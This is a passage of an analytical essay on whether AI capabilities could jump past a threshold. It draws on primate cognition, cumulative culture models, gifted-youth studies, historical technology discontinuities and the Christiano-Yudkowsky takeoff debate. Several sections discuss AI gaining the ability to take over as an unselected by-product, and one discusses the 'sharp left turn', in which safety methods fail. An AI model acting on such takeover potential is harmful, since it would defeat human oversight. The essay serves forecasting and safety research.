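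The tasks may also be too coarse to detect differences in general ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the apes, though a rhesus macaque's brain weighs about a fifth as much as a chimpanzee's. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also scored much like apes. If the tasks are too coarse, the tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks doesn't tell us much. The gap between 86% and 10% in learning by watching is too wide to dismiss in this way.

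### When did humans become powerful?

If the human brain changed suddenly, the archaeological record might show it. The archaeologist Richard Klein is the best-known proponent of the view that such a change happened. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes an argument for a late date, which holds that only remains from the last 40,000 years routinely show the inventiveness and social organisation of recent hunter-gatherers, and that fully modern behaviour first appeared in Africa about 50,000 years ago. Brains had reached their modern size long before then, so the change would have been in their wiring.

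McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, reject this account. They argue that it reflects the European record, and that many supposedly late behaviours, including bone tools, pigment use, fishing and long-distance trade, appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier. The finds are widely separated in place and time, which suggests that people developed modern behaviour piece by piece. Advocates of the late date set a high standard for such finds. For early art, for example, they want many clearly patterned objects from deep, sealed layers.

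The gradual record is evidence against a single late mutation that made people modern. It is weaker evidence against a threshold, because a species that becomes able to develop technology still needs time to accumulate it. The writer David Chapman, quoted in a comment on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, goes further. He says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the technologies which changed this came from cultural evolution, not greater innate intelligence. Another commenter replies that early *Homo sapiens* already depended on ways of preparing food that each generation had to learn from the last. That may well be right, but farming, cities and industry still arrived with no known growth in the brain.

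### Cumulative culture

The main rival explanation for human power is *cumulative culture*, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and that people make edible by leaching and toasting it at length. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years, so a clever person who skipped a step would notice nothing wrong. People therefore do better by following the tradition than by relying on their own judgement. A population of moderately intelligent people who keep and improve one another's ideas can also produce things that no lone genius could.

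Accurate copying matters a lot in such a process. Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites work by Lewis and Laland on how faithfully animals pass skills on. If each generation copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts ten generations on average, and at 95% it lasts twenty.

That is a steep curve, and it becomes a true threshold if old ideas lead to new ones. Suppose a group knows N techniques and retains each of them with probability p from one generation to the next. It discovers one technique per generation by luck and a further r for each technique it already has. The number in the next generation is then

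(p + r) × N + 1

Let r be 0.05. If p is 0.94, the group's knowledge levels off at 100 techniques. If p is 0.96, it grows forever. Turing's atomic pile has the same structure. But at 0.96, just above the threshold, growth settles at only about 1% a generation, so knowledge doubles about every 70 generations. A species could cross the threshold and leave no evidence of a revolution for thousands of years.

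Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, built a much fuller model, in which brains and culture evolve together. Large brains have drawbacks but can hold more useful knowledge, which helps individuals survive and have offspring. The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals, who have small brains and know nothing. Each one learns by trial and error or from its parent, and may get a second chance to learn from more successful members of its group. Some then move to other groups. Brain size and knowledge affect who survives to reproduce. Brain size, reliance on learning from others and the length of the learning period can all evolve.

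Under narrow conditions, this process reinforces itself, as accumulated knowledge favours brains that are good at learning from others and those brains accumulate more knowledge. Copying has to be accurate compared with what individuals can work out alone, learners need access to people who know different amounts, and somebody must have discovered something worth copying. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* adds that a species on this path can't easily stop, because a loss of knowledge or of accurate copying would push it back towards smaller brains. In a later simulation, *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, runaway growth also required a minimum starting level of both individual and social learning. The two models suggest why such a takeoff might be rare, but they can't establish that it happened in our ancestors, since each shows only what follows from its assumptions.

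### Does population size matter?

Other researchers put the threshold in the number of people. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who also worked on *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, published a model in 2004 to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost complex tools. In this model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by α, but copies vary by an amount β, so occasionally someone does better than the original. With N people, average skill changes in each generation by

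−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves only if the population N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), where α is the typical loss and β is the variation. The critical population is about 83 people if α is five times β, and about 616 if it is seven times β. A shrinking group would therefore lose its hardest techniques first.

Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) extended the model to groups that exchange migrants. They used it to argue that population density, without any change in the brain, could explain when and where modern behaviour appeared.

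*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* describes an objection by Bentley and O'Brien, who suggest that the result may come from two strong assumptions. One is that learners strongly prefer highly skilled teachers, when they might copy at random or follow social cues. The other is that skills vary along a curve with a long upper tail, which Henrich's formula uses and which makes exceptional copies fairly common. When the population rises from 100 to 10,000, the best copy improves by about 3.6 standard deviations under that curve but only about 1.3 under a normal bell curve, so a larger population would still help, but much less.

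The evidence from real societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more kinds of tools and more complex tools. But *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites Read's evidence of small populations that maintain highly complex technology. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) reports the argument by Krist Vaesen and colleagues that no data link the emergence of modern behaviour to population growth and that the Tasmanian record contradicts the population-size models. Population size may well affect how much a society can retain, but it is a doubtful explanation for the whole gap between humans and other apes.

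### A threshold in learning from others

Even if culture explains most of human power, something had to let humans accumulate culture. Living among people isn't enough, since the apes in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment had grown up in close contact with humans and still rarely learned a solution by watching. So some difference in the brain matters, but it may be a difference in how well individuals learn from one another and have little to do with how well they reason alone. The models also suggest that the difference could have been small.

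Cumulative culture therefore moves the threshold from raw cognition to learning from others. It also means that the large gain in capability goes to a population over many generations, while an individual's unaided ability changes little. Herrmann and colleagues think a person who grew up with no human company would develop few distinctively human skills.

Unlike early humans, language models learn from a vast store of human writing during training, and developers can copy a trained model exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AIs have had some knowledge of both from the start.

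### What was evolution selecting for?

Christiano replies to the chimpanzee argument, in a passage Ngo quotes at length, that evolution was not selecting for the things humans are now good at. Chimpanzees get little benefit from science or from passing on technology, so natural selection did not make them good at either, and it isn't surprising that fairly simple changes could make an ape much better at both. Even among humans, shared knowledge mostly benefits groups, whereas selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less. Evolution also doesn't select for skills because they will be useful to distant descendants.

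On this view, a process improves steadily at what it selects for but can improve abruptly at other things. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage. If a simple change would eventually make systems far more useful, they will look for it early and adopt it while the gain is still modest. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to grow without a jump like the one in human evolution.

Yudkowsky answers that what evolution produced matters more than what it was selecting for. The brains that helped people chip flint and outwit each other could also, with little further change, design nuclear reactors. So a small addition to some designs makes a mind capable in many fields at once, and AI developers could come across such a design too.

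Ngo's critique in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives rough odds for three explanations of why other animals lack advanced culture. He puts 40% on skills such as language and teaching being of little use until an animal's general and social abilities are nearly human. He puts 45% on Christiano's explanation, that selection did not favour cultural skills directly, and 15% on such skills being too complex for a less intelligent species to acquire. If Christiano's explanation is wrong, a jump could happen even when developers are looking for useful systems, because cultural skills would have become valuable, or attainable, only once other abilities were in place.

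Ngo sees some merit in Christiano's answer. Language needs a speaker and a listener, and listeners must be able to trust what they hear, so a single ape that could talk would gain little. But altruism faces similar obstacles, and it evolved in many species, probably starting among relatives. If a little culture had been very useful to chimpanzees, it could have started among relatives too.

Ngo also doubts that people will find every simple, powerful improvement promptly, and gives only a 30% chance that they will. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* criticised them. Modern AI may be especially prone to such oversights, because training settles a model's details and its developers don't fully understand the result. They may also be unable to specify the abilities they want, and so train on whatever is easy to measure. If insights are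 worth more when computing power is plentiful, a late one will bring a bigger jump.

These are guesses, as Ngo says, and the post reports only a small shift towards expecting very fast progress. Part of the critique also misses Christiano's point, which is more about what evolution and developers each optimize for than about how well they do it. Even clumsy developers who test every system for usefulness would notice a crude version of a valuable ability, provided that the crude version is useful at all. The disagreement is over whether it would be. If the first 40% answer is right, an early version of culture was worth little to an ape, and an early version of some AI ability might likewise be worth little to a developer.

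### The channel between generations

Pope (2023) raises a different objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, arguing that the human jump had a specific cause that is absent from AI development. The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working.

An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, because it passes on little besides its genes. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 were passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Brains could have been improving smoothly all along, with little visible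 effect until humans could pass on their learning.

AI training already has such a channel and wastes far less learning than evolution did. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, which learns from what people have written down, rather than training millions of tiny models and throwing away what they learn. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses far more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing their training would add little. Pope concludes that evolution is no evidence about sudden jumps in AI, although AI could still speed up for other reasons, such as AIs doing AI research.

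The explanation is persuasive about why human progress sped up so much, but it leaves out how humans came to pass on so much more than other apes. Herrmann and colleagues note that some other apes pass on behaviour socially, so social transmission existed in a limited form before humans. Better social learning is the obvious candidate for what expanded it. That would be a small change in cognition with a very large effect, which would match the threshold claim.

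*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues against discarding the evolutionary case altogether, because requiring a precedent's exact mechanism to apply would rule out nearly all arguments from precedent. That seems right, but a precedent is much weaker evidence once we know that its main cause is missing from the new case. Pope's argument is also less secure for AIs that work as agents than for models in training. An agent may spend days learning how to do a task and lose most of what it learned when the task ends, unless it keeps notes or its developer trains a later model on a record of its work. Better ways to retain such learning could bring a real gain in capability. But that gain would match the human one only if developers now discard many thousands of times more useful learning than they keep.

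### What carries over to AI

The gap between humans and chimpanzees is good evidence that large differences in power don't require a new kind of brain. But it is poor evidence of how often thresholds occur, because it is a single case, and only a species that had crossed one would be around to discuss it. Other animals don't show the same link between intelligence and dominance. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees are presumably smarter than the leopards they live alongside, yet leopards still kill them. The comparison with apes also can't settle whether a similar jump could happen again above the human level.

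Christiano's reply makes a jump in AI's usefulness less likely. But like AI Impacts' argument about market spending, it gives no reason to expect the same of takeover potential, because responsible developers don't try to increase that. Christiano's own reasoning implies that abilities can change abruptly when nobody is selecting for them. Evolution didn't select apes for the ability to do science, and AI development could likewise produce the ability to take over as a by-product.

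## Could there be a further threshold above the human level?

The step from ape to human is weak evidence about what lies above us if it could happen only once. Deutsch and Vinding believe it could happen only once, Deutsch because of what minds can understand in principle and Vinding because of what people have already learned. Those who expect another step cite the brain's physical limits and the large differences in achievement between people whose brains are nearly alike.

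### Deutsch's argument from universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch describes inventions that improved gradually and then suddenly became able to do everything of a certain kind. He calls this a jump to universality. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their positions can express any whole number. A rival system may be quicker to use, but it can't express any additional whole numbers.

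Computers made the same jump. In 1936 Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. An old laptop can therefore run whatever a supercomputer runs, only much more slowly. Deutsch extends this to minds, roughly as follows:

1. Brains obey the laws of physics, and a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Whatever a greater mind does is therefore a computation.
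2. People can carry out any computation too, with pencil and paper or a machine if necessary.
3. Understanding something means having a good explanation of it, and people can create an explanation of anything that has one.
4. So a greater mind could beat a human one only in speed and memory.

Step 3 is the least secure. Turing proved his result about computers, but nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough to prove anything similar about people. Deutsch replies that putting part of the world beyond human understanding is as bad as appealing to the supernatural. That is a reason to think everything has an explanation, but not that humans could find every one. We have never come across an idea that no human could grasp, but we might not recognise such an idea.

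### What a computation costs

Even if people could in principle understand anything, it might take them far too long. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word it writes. A person doing one operation a second by hand would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word, and would learn nothing about what the text meant.

The essayist Gwern makes the same point in *Complexity no Bar to AI* by imagining an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. The ant could perhaps understand human civilisation, but it will never exist, and most of the understanding would be in the notebooks.

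A difference in speed alone can therefore determine which discoveries are within reach. Suppose a discovery requires someone to notice that certain known facts fit together, and there are 100 facts to choose from. A person who checked one combination a second without a break would get through all 161,700 sets of three in under two days, but the roughly 1.2 billion sets of six would take 38 years. A mind a thousand times faster could check the sets of six in two weeks. Real researchers use judgement to skip most of the combinations, but the length of a career still limits how many they can check.

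Another argument against a further threshold is that the computation some problems require grows steeply with their size. If each extra element doubles the work, a thousand times more computing power can handle only about ten more elements. Some critics conclude that a superhuman AI would achieve little more than people do. Gwern answers that such results usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a problem of this kind, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Chess and Go are also hard in this formal sense, and machines play both better than any person. We can't infer from universality or the difficulty of computation how far above people a mind could get.

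### Vinding's one-time change

Vinding argues that people have already made many of the biggest advances, and that these can't happen again. Physicists can already predict the motion of the planets so accurately that a better theory could improve the predictions only slightly. Biologists can discover evolution by natural selection only once. Our ancestors used only the energy they digested, while people now harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and any further growth, however large, would only extend what they already do.

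People can also say a good deal about minds far beyond their own, while chimpanzees know nothing comparable about humans. Vinding quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who points out that we can calculate how much computing a machine powered by an entire star could do, and how long its messages would take to reach another star.

This is a good objection to the idea that a superhuman AI would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. But understanding an opponent in outline isn't enough to compete with it. A beginner at chess knows all the rules and can confidently predict that the world champion will win, but can't predict how. Differences of degree can also be decisive. A society with a thousand times our energy could presumably overpower us without any new kind of ability.

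The argument also shows only that these particular steps are in the past. An ape listing its species' great advances wouldn't mention science as one still to come. Similarly, if humans entirely lack some ability, we would have trouble identifying it.

### Faster, more numerous or better minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass ours. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation or person. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. If Deutsch's argument is right, the first two are possible but the third is not, unless "smarter" just means more speed and memory.

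Machines have advantages over people in speed and number. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors go through billions of cycles a second, and that people can hold only four or five items in working memory at once. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in under an hour. Training a human expert takes decades, but once a model is trained, its developer can make as many copies as its computers can run.

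These advantages could be enormous without creating a threshold, because speed and the number of copies can grow smoothly as hardware improves. Copying seems more likely than speed to cause a sudden change, if developers could combine everything that thousands of copies learned into one model. That would resemble the start of cumulative culture, although it would change how minds share knowledge without requiring any one of them to think better.

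Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence starts from people who lack a single ability, such as those with congenital amusia, who can't recognise simple tunes but are normal in most other respects. Such cases suggest that some talents depend on specialised brain circuits as well as general brainpower, so there may be useful talents for which no human has the circuits. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but nobody can say what those talents are or how much they would add. Bostrom also argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so the distinction matters more for how quickly AI could gain power than for how much it could eventually gain.

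### Von Neumann and the professors

The most gifted people might provide evidence on whether a better brain design can bring large gains above the ordinary human level. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes the computer engineer Wei Dai, who argues that von Neumann's brain must have had almost the same architecture as a typical professor's and could hardly have contained separate improvements to many different parts. Dai therefore speculates that a few small design changes might improve an AI by a similar amount, and that a small project could find them first.

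A related argument, in the forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, is that a small gain in intelligence near Einstein's level must bring a large gain in what someone can achieve. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid) and introduced special relativity. Yet according to the post, he was only somewhat better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections.

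Dai argues that a small change in design can produce a large gain in cognition, while the Einstein argument is that a small gain in cognition can produce a large gain in capability. Only the second describes a threshold in the sense of World A, and a commenter on the post offers a simple alternative explanation for it, which is that someone slightly ahead of everyone else reaches the undiscovered results first. If one physicist needs nine years to solve a problem and another needs ten, the first gets all the credit, although the difference in ability is small and nothing special happens at that level.

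Another problem with Dai's argument is that repairing a design may be much easier than improving it. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* compares a slow car with a rocket car that is slow because its fuel tank is broken. An afternoon's work might make the rocket car fast, because somebody has already designed nearly all of it. Getting from the first cars to a rocket car took about two centuries. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) includes a genetic version of this argument. Random changes to a machine are more likely to make it worse than better, and every generation acquires new harmful mutations, so people may differ in intelligence partly because some have more broken parts than others.

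Another commenter on the Einstein post explains Einstein much as Christiano explains the gap between humans and apes. Evolution did not select for skill at abstract physics, so small adjustments to a brain could greatly improve it. Similar adjustments would improve AI models less, because developers already train them to reason about abstract problems. But AI models can have broken parts too, and a developer who fixed a serious flaw in training might see a large improvement at once.

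### Achievement within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed very high-scoring American children since the 1970s, offers better evidence than the two hand-picked cases of Einstein and von Neumann. By age 13, the children took the SAT, a college entrance exam for much older students, so even the most able rarely got full marks. According to Benbow (2009), IQs in the top 1% run from about 137 to over 200, more than a third of the whole range.

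In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) conclude that there is no level above which ability stops mattering, although many people believe there is. They divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by score. Over 25 years later, the top quarter were considerably more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a publication, a patent or an income in the top 5%.

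Better qualifications don't fully explain the difference. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* reports on 1,586 people from the top 1% and compares those with the same highest degree. At each level, from bachelor's to doctorate, people with higher childhood mathematics scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

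Doctorates give a rough idea of the shape of the curve. Kell (2013) describes 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13. The table compares them with the top 1% and the general population. The middle column is based on the assumption that ability follows a bell curve.

| Group | Average ability (standard deviations above the mean) | Share with a doctorate |
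|---|---|---|
| General population | 0 | 2% |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 22% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 4.0 | 44% |

The share of people with a doctorate rises by about 7.5 percentage points per standard deviation of ability up to the top 1%, and by about 17 points beyond it, so the returns to ability seem to increase. But the odds of having a doctorate multiply by about 2.7 per standard deviation in the first range and about 2.2 in the second, so by that measure the returns fall a little. A second group, 259 people from the top 1 in 10,000 identified by Duke University, had a lower rate of 37%. On either measure, greater ability continues to bring more success, and there is no obvious level at which success jumps.

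These data have serious limits as evidence about AI. Having a doctorate or a patent is a yes-or-no outcome, so we can't use it to tell whether the best people's work is ten times as valuable as other people's. Tenured jobs and high incomes depend on beating others, so they partly measure rank. Family background and interests may also affect both early scores and later careers. A standard deviation describes how people differ from one another, but we can't infer from it how large a change in the brain produces the difference or what would happen beyond the best human.

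### Is generality all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, draws nearly the opposite lesson from universal computers. In *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, Ruthenis argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. A system that has it can model anything, including things unlike any it has met, and use those models to plan. Deutsch infers from universality that nothing can be fundamentally superior to a human mind. Ruthenis agrees that human minds are universal, but expects an AI to jump in ability when it becomes universal too. Ruthenis expects it to surpass people soon afterwards, because brains have limited computing power and people can't freely rewrite their own instincts.

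On this view, language models of the time knew a vast number of existing methods but couldn't develop new ones, and systems without general intelligence would be useless for real intellectual progress. AI models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Either they acquired general intelligence without the dramatic change that Ruthenis predicted, or systems that lack it can do important original work.

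Several replies to the post question the analogy. One commenter points out that very simple systems can be universal computers, so the threshold is very low and there is none above it. Another adds that engineers passed it decades ago and have since combined computers with many kinds of planning program, without the leap that Ruthenis describes. A third compares general intelligence to programming languages that can express any program but hardly anyone would want to use. Humans may be only just over the threshold in this sense, since they need years of education to learn quantum physics.

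Another reply is an analogy with the same mathematics as Turing's atomic pile, in which the approach to the threshold can be gradual. If each idea leads to r more on average, one idea produces 1 / (1 − r) ideas in total, including itself. That total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9. It grows without limit as r approaches 1, but that growth would give some warning before r reached 1.

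The most important reply for safety is that an AI that gained general intelligence might simply be like a human, and so generally unable to take over the world. The jump might end at or below the human level, and ability might then rise at an ordinary pace. Developers could then study a generally intelligent AI while it was still weak, and use what they learned on stronger ones.

Ruthenis agrees that the new ability might start small, with little computing power and little influence over what the model does. But developers might fail to notice it, since the model would behave much like earlier ones. Ruthenis worries that because language models are already so capable without general intelligence, the first one to acquire it could become strongly superhuman within a few steps of a single training run. This version of the missing-piece argument depends on the ability growing from weak to dominant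 before anyone tests the model again. Ruthenis suggests monitoring models throughout training and stopping as soon as general intelligence appears, which would require tools that can recognise it inside a model.

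## How often do technologies jump past their trends?

The history of technology provides many more cases to study than the single gap between apes and humans. AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 technological trends, such as building height and the speed of messages across the Atlantic, to get a starting estimate of how likely a jump is in AI.

### Thirty-eight trends

To find trends with jumps, AI Impacts asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a reward for good ones, and searched online for graphs with abrupt rises. This produced about ninety candidates, many of which lacked usable data. Because the search favored jumps, the results are at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in general. The researchers did leave out measures that were bound to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street from a shop her household had just found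 to be the cheapest.

They sized each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump surprising. If it was, they called the jump robust. These are the totals from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020:

| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
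| Robust jumps | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with any jump | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with a robust jump | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events caused the 14 large robust jumps, because one event can move several measures.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
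| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

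The average trend had a large robust jump about once in a thousand years, which would imply a 2% chance of one in any twenty-year period. That is probably too low for a modern technology, since some of the trends cover long stretches of ancient history and most of the jumps came after 1800. The share of a trend's total progress that came from large robust jumps, which averaged 14%, may be a better guide.

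Grace reports that features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7. One jump came from the Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in the First World War. It shot 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile, but it carried a small payload and could hit nothing smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but hadn't been worth building.

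A jump can also be predictable. An intercontinental missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. That speed was hundreds of years ahead of the trend for planes. Anyone following rocket speeds before 1957 could have predicted that the crossing record would jump once rockets could fly far enough. The two AI trends in the survey, chess and image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years.

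### Nuclear weapons

People who expect a jump in AI cite explosives more often than any other case. Over about a thousand years, the best explosive went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to nearly twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That was a jump of about eleven doublings, which would have taken about 5,500 years at the old rate of two per thousand years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact dates and gets about 7,000 years. According to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), the best weapons were 5 million times as powerful as TNT by 1960.

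The cost of an explosion did not fall in the same way. AI Impacts estimates the price of the energy in one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear, 1946, making one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Nuclear, 1946, including development | $111,000 |

These figures are rough. The cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asks a pilot whether he knows what his bomb cost. The figures for conventional explosives cover only the material, while the nuclear ones cover the whole weapon. Still, the figures show no sign of a leap in explosive power per dollar.

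Explosive power is only a means to an end for armies, though. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares nuclear weapons with firebombing by cost per person killed. On this measure, the wartime bombs were about as cheap as firebombing, even including development costs, and by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper. A tenfold gain within a few years is large, but it is much smaller than the gain in power per kilogram.

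AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the change in cost was so much smaller because people search hard for ways to improve the things they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. They cared more about the cost of explosives than about their weight. Governments had not been waiting until the bomb was just worth its price. The page points out that hardly any physicists thought such a bomb possible until a few years before its use, and that nobody had considered the investment and turned it down.

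AI Impacts attributes the leap in power to the enormous difference between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei. The chain reaction was not the direct cause of this leap either. When Yudkowsky compares AI with a nuclear pile, he is referring to the pile's quick change from inert to violently reactive as it grows, so the price of bombs is irrelevant to his comparison.

### The slightly worse version

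Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a cruder version of an invention generally comes before the finished one. If the cruder version has nearly the same effect, most of the effect arrives before the finished product does. An AI a little below "incredibly intelligent" would already bring almost as much economic growth and military power.

Competition for profit strengthens the argument. If a company could raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, a rival could have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that merely transformed the economy, and collected the profits in the meantime. Christiano therefore predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows roughly 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. According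 to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano expects exceptions to gradual progress in fields where few people are working, because a clever newcomer can leap ahead there. But the first version of an invention usually has little effect, and by the time it matters, an industry is competing to improve it. The first aeroplanes, for example, had to get much better before they were important. Christiano thinks the atomic bomb is about as extreme an exception as is plausible, and notes that the country that built it accounted for roughly 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

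Yudkowsky replied in a series of online discussions in 2021, agreeing that a slightly worse version of a technology nearly always exists but denying that it has nearly the same effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did, and it produced no useful power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not planes that could fly at a fifth of the speed. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

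These examples show that a design can be nearly complete and almost useless, as in the missing-piece argument. They are weaker evidence of sudden effects on the world, because the first pile and the first plane didn't do much. Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires that the first AI past the threshold can go from a working prototype to enormous power before anyone else catches up. He expects this because a developer could give a promising prototype far more computing power at once, whereas the Wright brothers couldn't quickly make their plane a hundred times bigger.

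### Choosing the measure

Yudkowsky also objects that people can nearly always find a smooth curve once they know how things turned out. To illustrate this, Alexander imagines an AI whose "effective IQ" triples every year, although nobody can measure it well at the time. A minor journal reports some progress on a test in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Researchers later discover the right measure and conclude that progress had been steady.

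Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into this problem when they discussed Go. Christiano measured progress in stones, the handicap given to a weaker player, and estimated that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was about five years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky suspected that stones made the advance look more predictable than it was, and preferred Elo ratings. Christiano then calculated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and that AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in 5, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He thought part of the gain came from better hardware and a flaw in the ratings, but settled on about ten years and agreed that this was a lot bigger than five. So whether Go had a jump by AI Impacts' ten-year standard depended partly on the unit.

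The historical survey has similar problems. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the 2,085-year jump exists only for short messages. The *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of a trend of constant percentage growth. But British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if that is the right trend, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

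Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against the survey than against a hand-picked graph, because AI Impacts chose measures that seemed likely to jump. It is also weaker against Christiano's forecast about world output, which he fixed in advance. Yudkowsky's separate objection to that forecast is that regulation could keep world output on trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore the regulators appears. Christiano agrees that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds.

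Both sides of the threshold debate would need a record of AI's takeover potential, and nobody has one. The survey suggests that a technology's value for money usually improves smoothly, while features that developers aren't trying to improve often jump. Takeover potential is closer to one of those features, since developers don't try to increase it.

### One simple algorithm

AI might still be an exception to the historical pattern if general intelligence depends on one simple idea that nobody has found. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes a detailed case for this. Byrnes, who studies how AI modelled on the brain could be made safe, argues as follows:

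1. The human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated about 100 million times. It has to be fairly simple, since the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome.
2. That one design invented farming, science and rockets without any modification for each task.
3. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.
4. Large language models don't have it, and will not become superhuman in general however much their developers improve them.

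Byrnes guesses that once a system of the new kind does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of work, and at most about two calendar years. It might happen within one training run. AI wouldn't need to improve itself for this to happen, although self-improvement could shorten the process further.

Byrnes replies that the slightly worse version would attract little notice. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to learn this way took a lot of work, and making it strongly superhuman took very little more. A brain-like system would also have to compete with language models, so it would earn little money or attention until it could do things they couldn't. Byrnes thinks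 the hard part of developing it would be finished by then.

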